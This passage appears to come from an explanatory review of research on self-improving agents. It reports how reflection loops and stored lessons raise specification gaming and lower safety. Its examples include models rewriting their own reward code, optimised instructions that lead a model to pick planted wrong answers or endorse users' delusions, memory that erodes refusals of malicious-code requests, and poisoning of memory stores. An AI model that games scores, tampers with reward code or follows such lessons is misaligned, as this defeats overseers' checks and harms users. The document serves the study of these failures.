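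GPT-4o-mini never gamed this task in 10,240 independent attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, because zero cases in 10,240 attempts puts the true rate very probably below 0.03%, and ten retries without memory would then produce gaming in at most 0.3% of runs. GPT-4o and o1-mini gamed the task in 0.2% and 1.1% of single attempts. With reflection, rates for models other than GPT-4o-mini rose to as much as 97%, and more capable models tended to need fewer reflections.

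The setup made gaming as likely as possible because no honest report could receive a high reward. The model also saw its low scores along with its reflections, so the comparison with independent attempts can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the reflections. Some models may simply have inferred that the user wanted a different answer. In the most extreme task, the model had access to the code that computed its reward, but reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to change that code.

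McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts from the easier tasks. In two of three training runs that used attempts made with reflection, the trained model occasionally rewrote its reward code. It never did so after training on single attempts. Reflection may therefore matter more when developers use its results as training data, although three small runs are weak evidence.

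### Gaming in later systems

Newer models game scores even without a reflection loop. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested did this across eight environments, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least. In four pairs of open models, training for reasoning raised the rate by 32% to 170%. A retry loop that uses a model trained this way therefore starts from a higher rate of gaming. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

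Gaming is also common in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly modify a program and software keeps the versions that score well. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users, a critique step caught many flawed scoring rules before a search began, but the search often exposed others. One user said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

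Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied a loop that rewrites guidance directly. They used GEPA, a method in which an optimiser model reads a batch of attempts with their scores and revises the instructions for a second model, which does the tasks. The software keeps a revision if it raises the average score on that batch. They deliberately gave three tasks flawed scores:

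- **Trivia.** Half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded that answer.
- **Delusional beliefs.** Users asked about implausible ideas, such as a device in their body that listens to their thoughts. The score rewarded agreement, but only with users who trusted AI uncritically.
- **Word puzzles.** The model had to connect two words through common phrases and then list the weaknesses of its answer. The grader read that list too, so honest criticism could lower the score.

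Under one set of trivia instructions, the model had to choose whatever answer appeared in any checking code it found, even if that answer was wrong. It gave the planted answer 98% of the time.

In most of these experiments, the researchers had asked the optimiser to look for such strategies, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them. Without that request, it still found the trivia trick easily, but in the other two tasks only one of nine runs produced instructions that led to gaming more than 60% of the time. A loop that rewrites guidance can therefore discover gaming without being asked to, but the optimisers tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) often didn't.

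### Harmless lessons and harmful requests

Lessons can affect safety even when the score is sound. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect lessons from ordinary website and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. They tested seven models on three safety benchmarks, using workflows built in advance. The share of harmful requests that agents carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

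They also tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the effect. In a second experiment, they used ReasoningBank, which adds lessons as tasks arrive, and compared it with a prompt of the same length that had extra detail in the instructions and no lessons. These are the shares of harmful requests carried out on BrowserART, a benchmark for agents that operate a web browser:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
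|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length clearly wasn't the cause, but the control doesn't show which part of the lessons mattered, because the researchers didn't test irrelevant lessons under the same heading.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases where lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved lessons on how to carry out actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as opening a container and putting something inside. The lessons described how to finish tasks but rarely when to refuse them. Showing GPT-4o more lessons at a time made it less safe.

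In 18% to 39% of the household cases, however, the lessons mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. Part of the measured harm therefore comes from greater competence, with no change in the agent's willingness to refuse. That is still a safety problem, but better refusal training might not have prevented it.

In practice, agents also receive harmful requests while building their memory. When GPT-4o's memory included successful attempts at 50 harmful tasks, the agent became less safe over time. Records of refusals limited the damage but also led the agent to refuse legitimate requests more often.

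An earlier paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), found a larger drop in safety with a coding agent. The agent, running on a large Qwen3 model, worked through SWE-Bench-Verified three times and saved strategies from its attempts. With those strategies, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% without them, and successfully carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The comparison had no length-matched control, but the BrowserART results suggest that length wouldn't explain much of the drop.

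### When past rewards become a rule

Shao and colleagues also tested agents whose memory linked an action to good ratings. They wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent had earned good ratings by reassuring patients, so it told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. The seven models took actions of this kind in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the history. The researchers wrote the histories, so the test shows how readily models follow a misleading memory, but not how often they would build one.

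In one simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour was checked on ten test requests every ten rounds. It was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. A single simulated agent and ten test requests can't show how typical this is, but the example suggests that one wrongly rated event can do more damage than gradual drift.

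Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced unsafe actions in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. It also raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

An agent can learn a bad habit from its record of rewards without writing any lessons. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models a smaller reward for solving maths problems with a coding tool than for solving them directly. The models worked through rounds of easy problems that didn't need the tool, and the results stayed in the prompt. After five rounds, a small Qwen3 model that the researchers had trained to use the tool used it on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The researchers call this a loss of alignment, but the model could equally be overgeneralising from easy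 tasks.

A stored strategy can also become unsafe when the rules change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes agents whose efficient revisions passed every initial test and then became unsafe when a new authorisation requirement took effect. Because the system chose revisions by their old scores, it kept the unsafe ones even when its archive contained correct alternatives. Developers can prevent this by retesting saved versions whenever permissions change.

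Outsiders may also tamper with a memory store by planting entries that the agent later treats as its own experience. Systems should therefore restrict who can add entries and record where each one came from.

### Can people catch bad lessons by reading them?

In the original Reflexion paper, Shinn and colleagues suggest that written memory could make agents easier to understand, and that people could monitor reflections to check an agent's intentions before it uses a tool. Such monitoring works only if the text states the problem plainly, the reader can recognise the problem, and the agent's behaviour depends on the text. Someone also has to read the text, which is easy with Reflexion's three notes but would take about eight hours with the 155,000-token store that ReasoningBank built in one test.

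Biddulph and Carroll provide the best evidence that harmful guidance can be easy to spot. They asked another model whether the instructions behind each gamed answer described the gaming, and did the same for the written reasoning of models that had learned to game the same scores through reinforcement learning. On the word puzzles, instructions that led to frequent gaming described it for 93% of gamed answers, compared with 1% for the reasoning. But the 93% came from runs where the researchers had asked the optimiser to look for gaming strategies. In the one run where the optimiser found the word-puzzle trick by itself, the instructions described it for 32% of gamed answers.

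Having a model edit the instructions also helped, though on the word puzzles the editor needed to know the specific trick. Gaming there fell from 47% to 25% when the editor was told about the trick, but only to 43% when it was given a general definition of gaming. With only the definition, it left in "Do NOT include critique" because it didn't know that users had asked for a critique. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Some harmful instructions were also indirect. One told the model to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience, even though the instruction didn't mention agreeing with them.

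A false lesson can be worded as clearly and confidently as a true one, as Reflexion's mistaken diagnosis of the mug task shows. Lee and colleagues link each lesson to its source run, which would also help a human reviewer, although reading the run takes much longer than reading the lesson. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, concludes that reflection systems update their beliefs well but validate them poorly. It describes a remedy in which different agents attempt the tasks, a separate model writes the lessons, and the system stores only the lessons that pass a consensus check.

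A reviewer checking lessons one at a time would not have caught the problem Zhao and colleagues found, because each lesson was true and harmless on its own. The reviewer would have had no obvious reason to delete advice on opening a cupboard. To find this kind of harm, a developer has to test the agent on harmful requests with and without its memory. If the memory is the cause, the developer can delete all of it.

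Reading an agent's lessons also can't explain its behavior if it ignores them, as some agents do when researchers replace their lessons with nonsense. In Biddulph and Carroll's trivia task, 30 of the 56 sets of instructions that led to little gaming still told the model to game. Most of those 30 asked it to repeat an earlier answer, while the user's message told it not to.

Deleting some instructions and measuring what changes is a better way to learn which ones matter. Biddulph and Carroll had a model do this repeatedly, and on each task it could cut the instructions to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score. The shorter versions still described the gaming, and a human reviewer would have had less irrelevant text to read.
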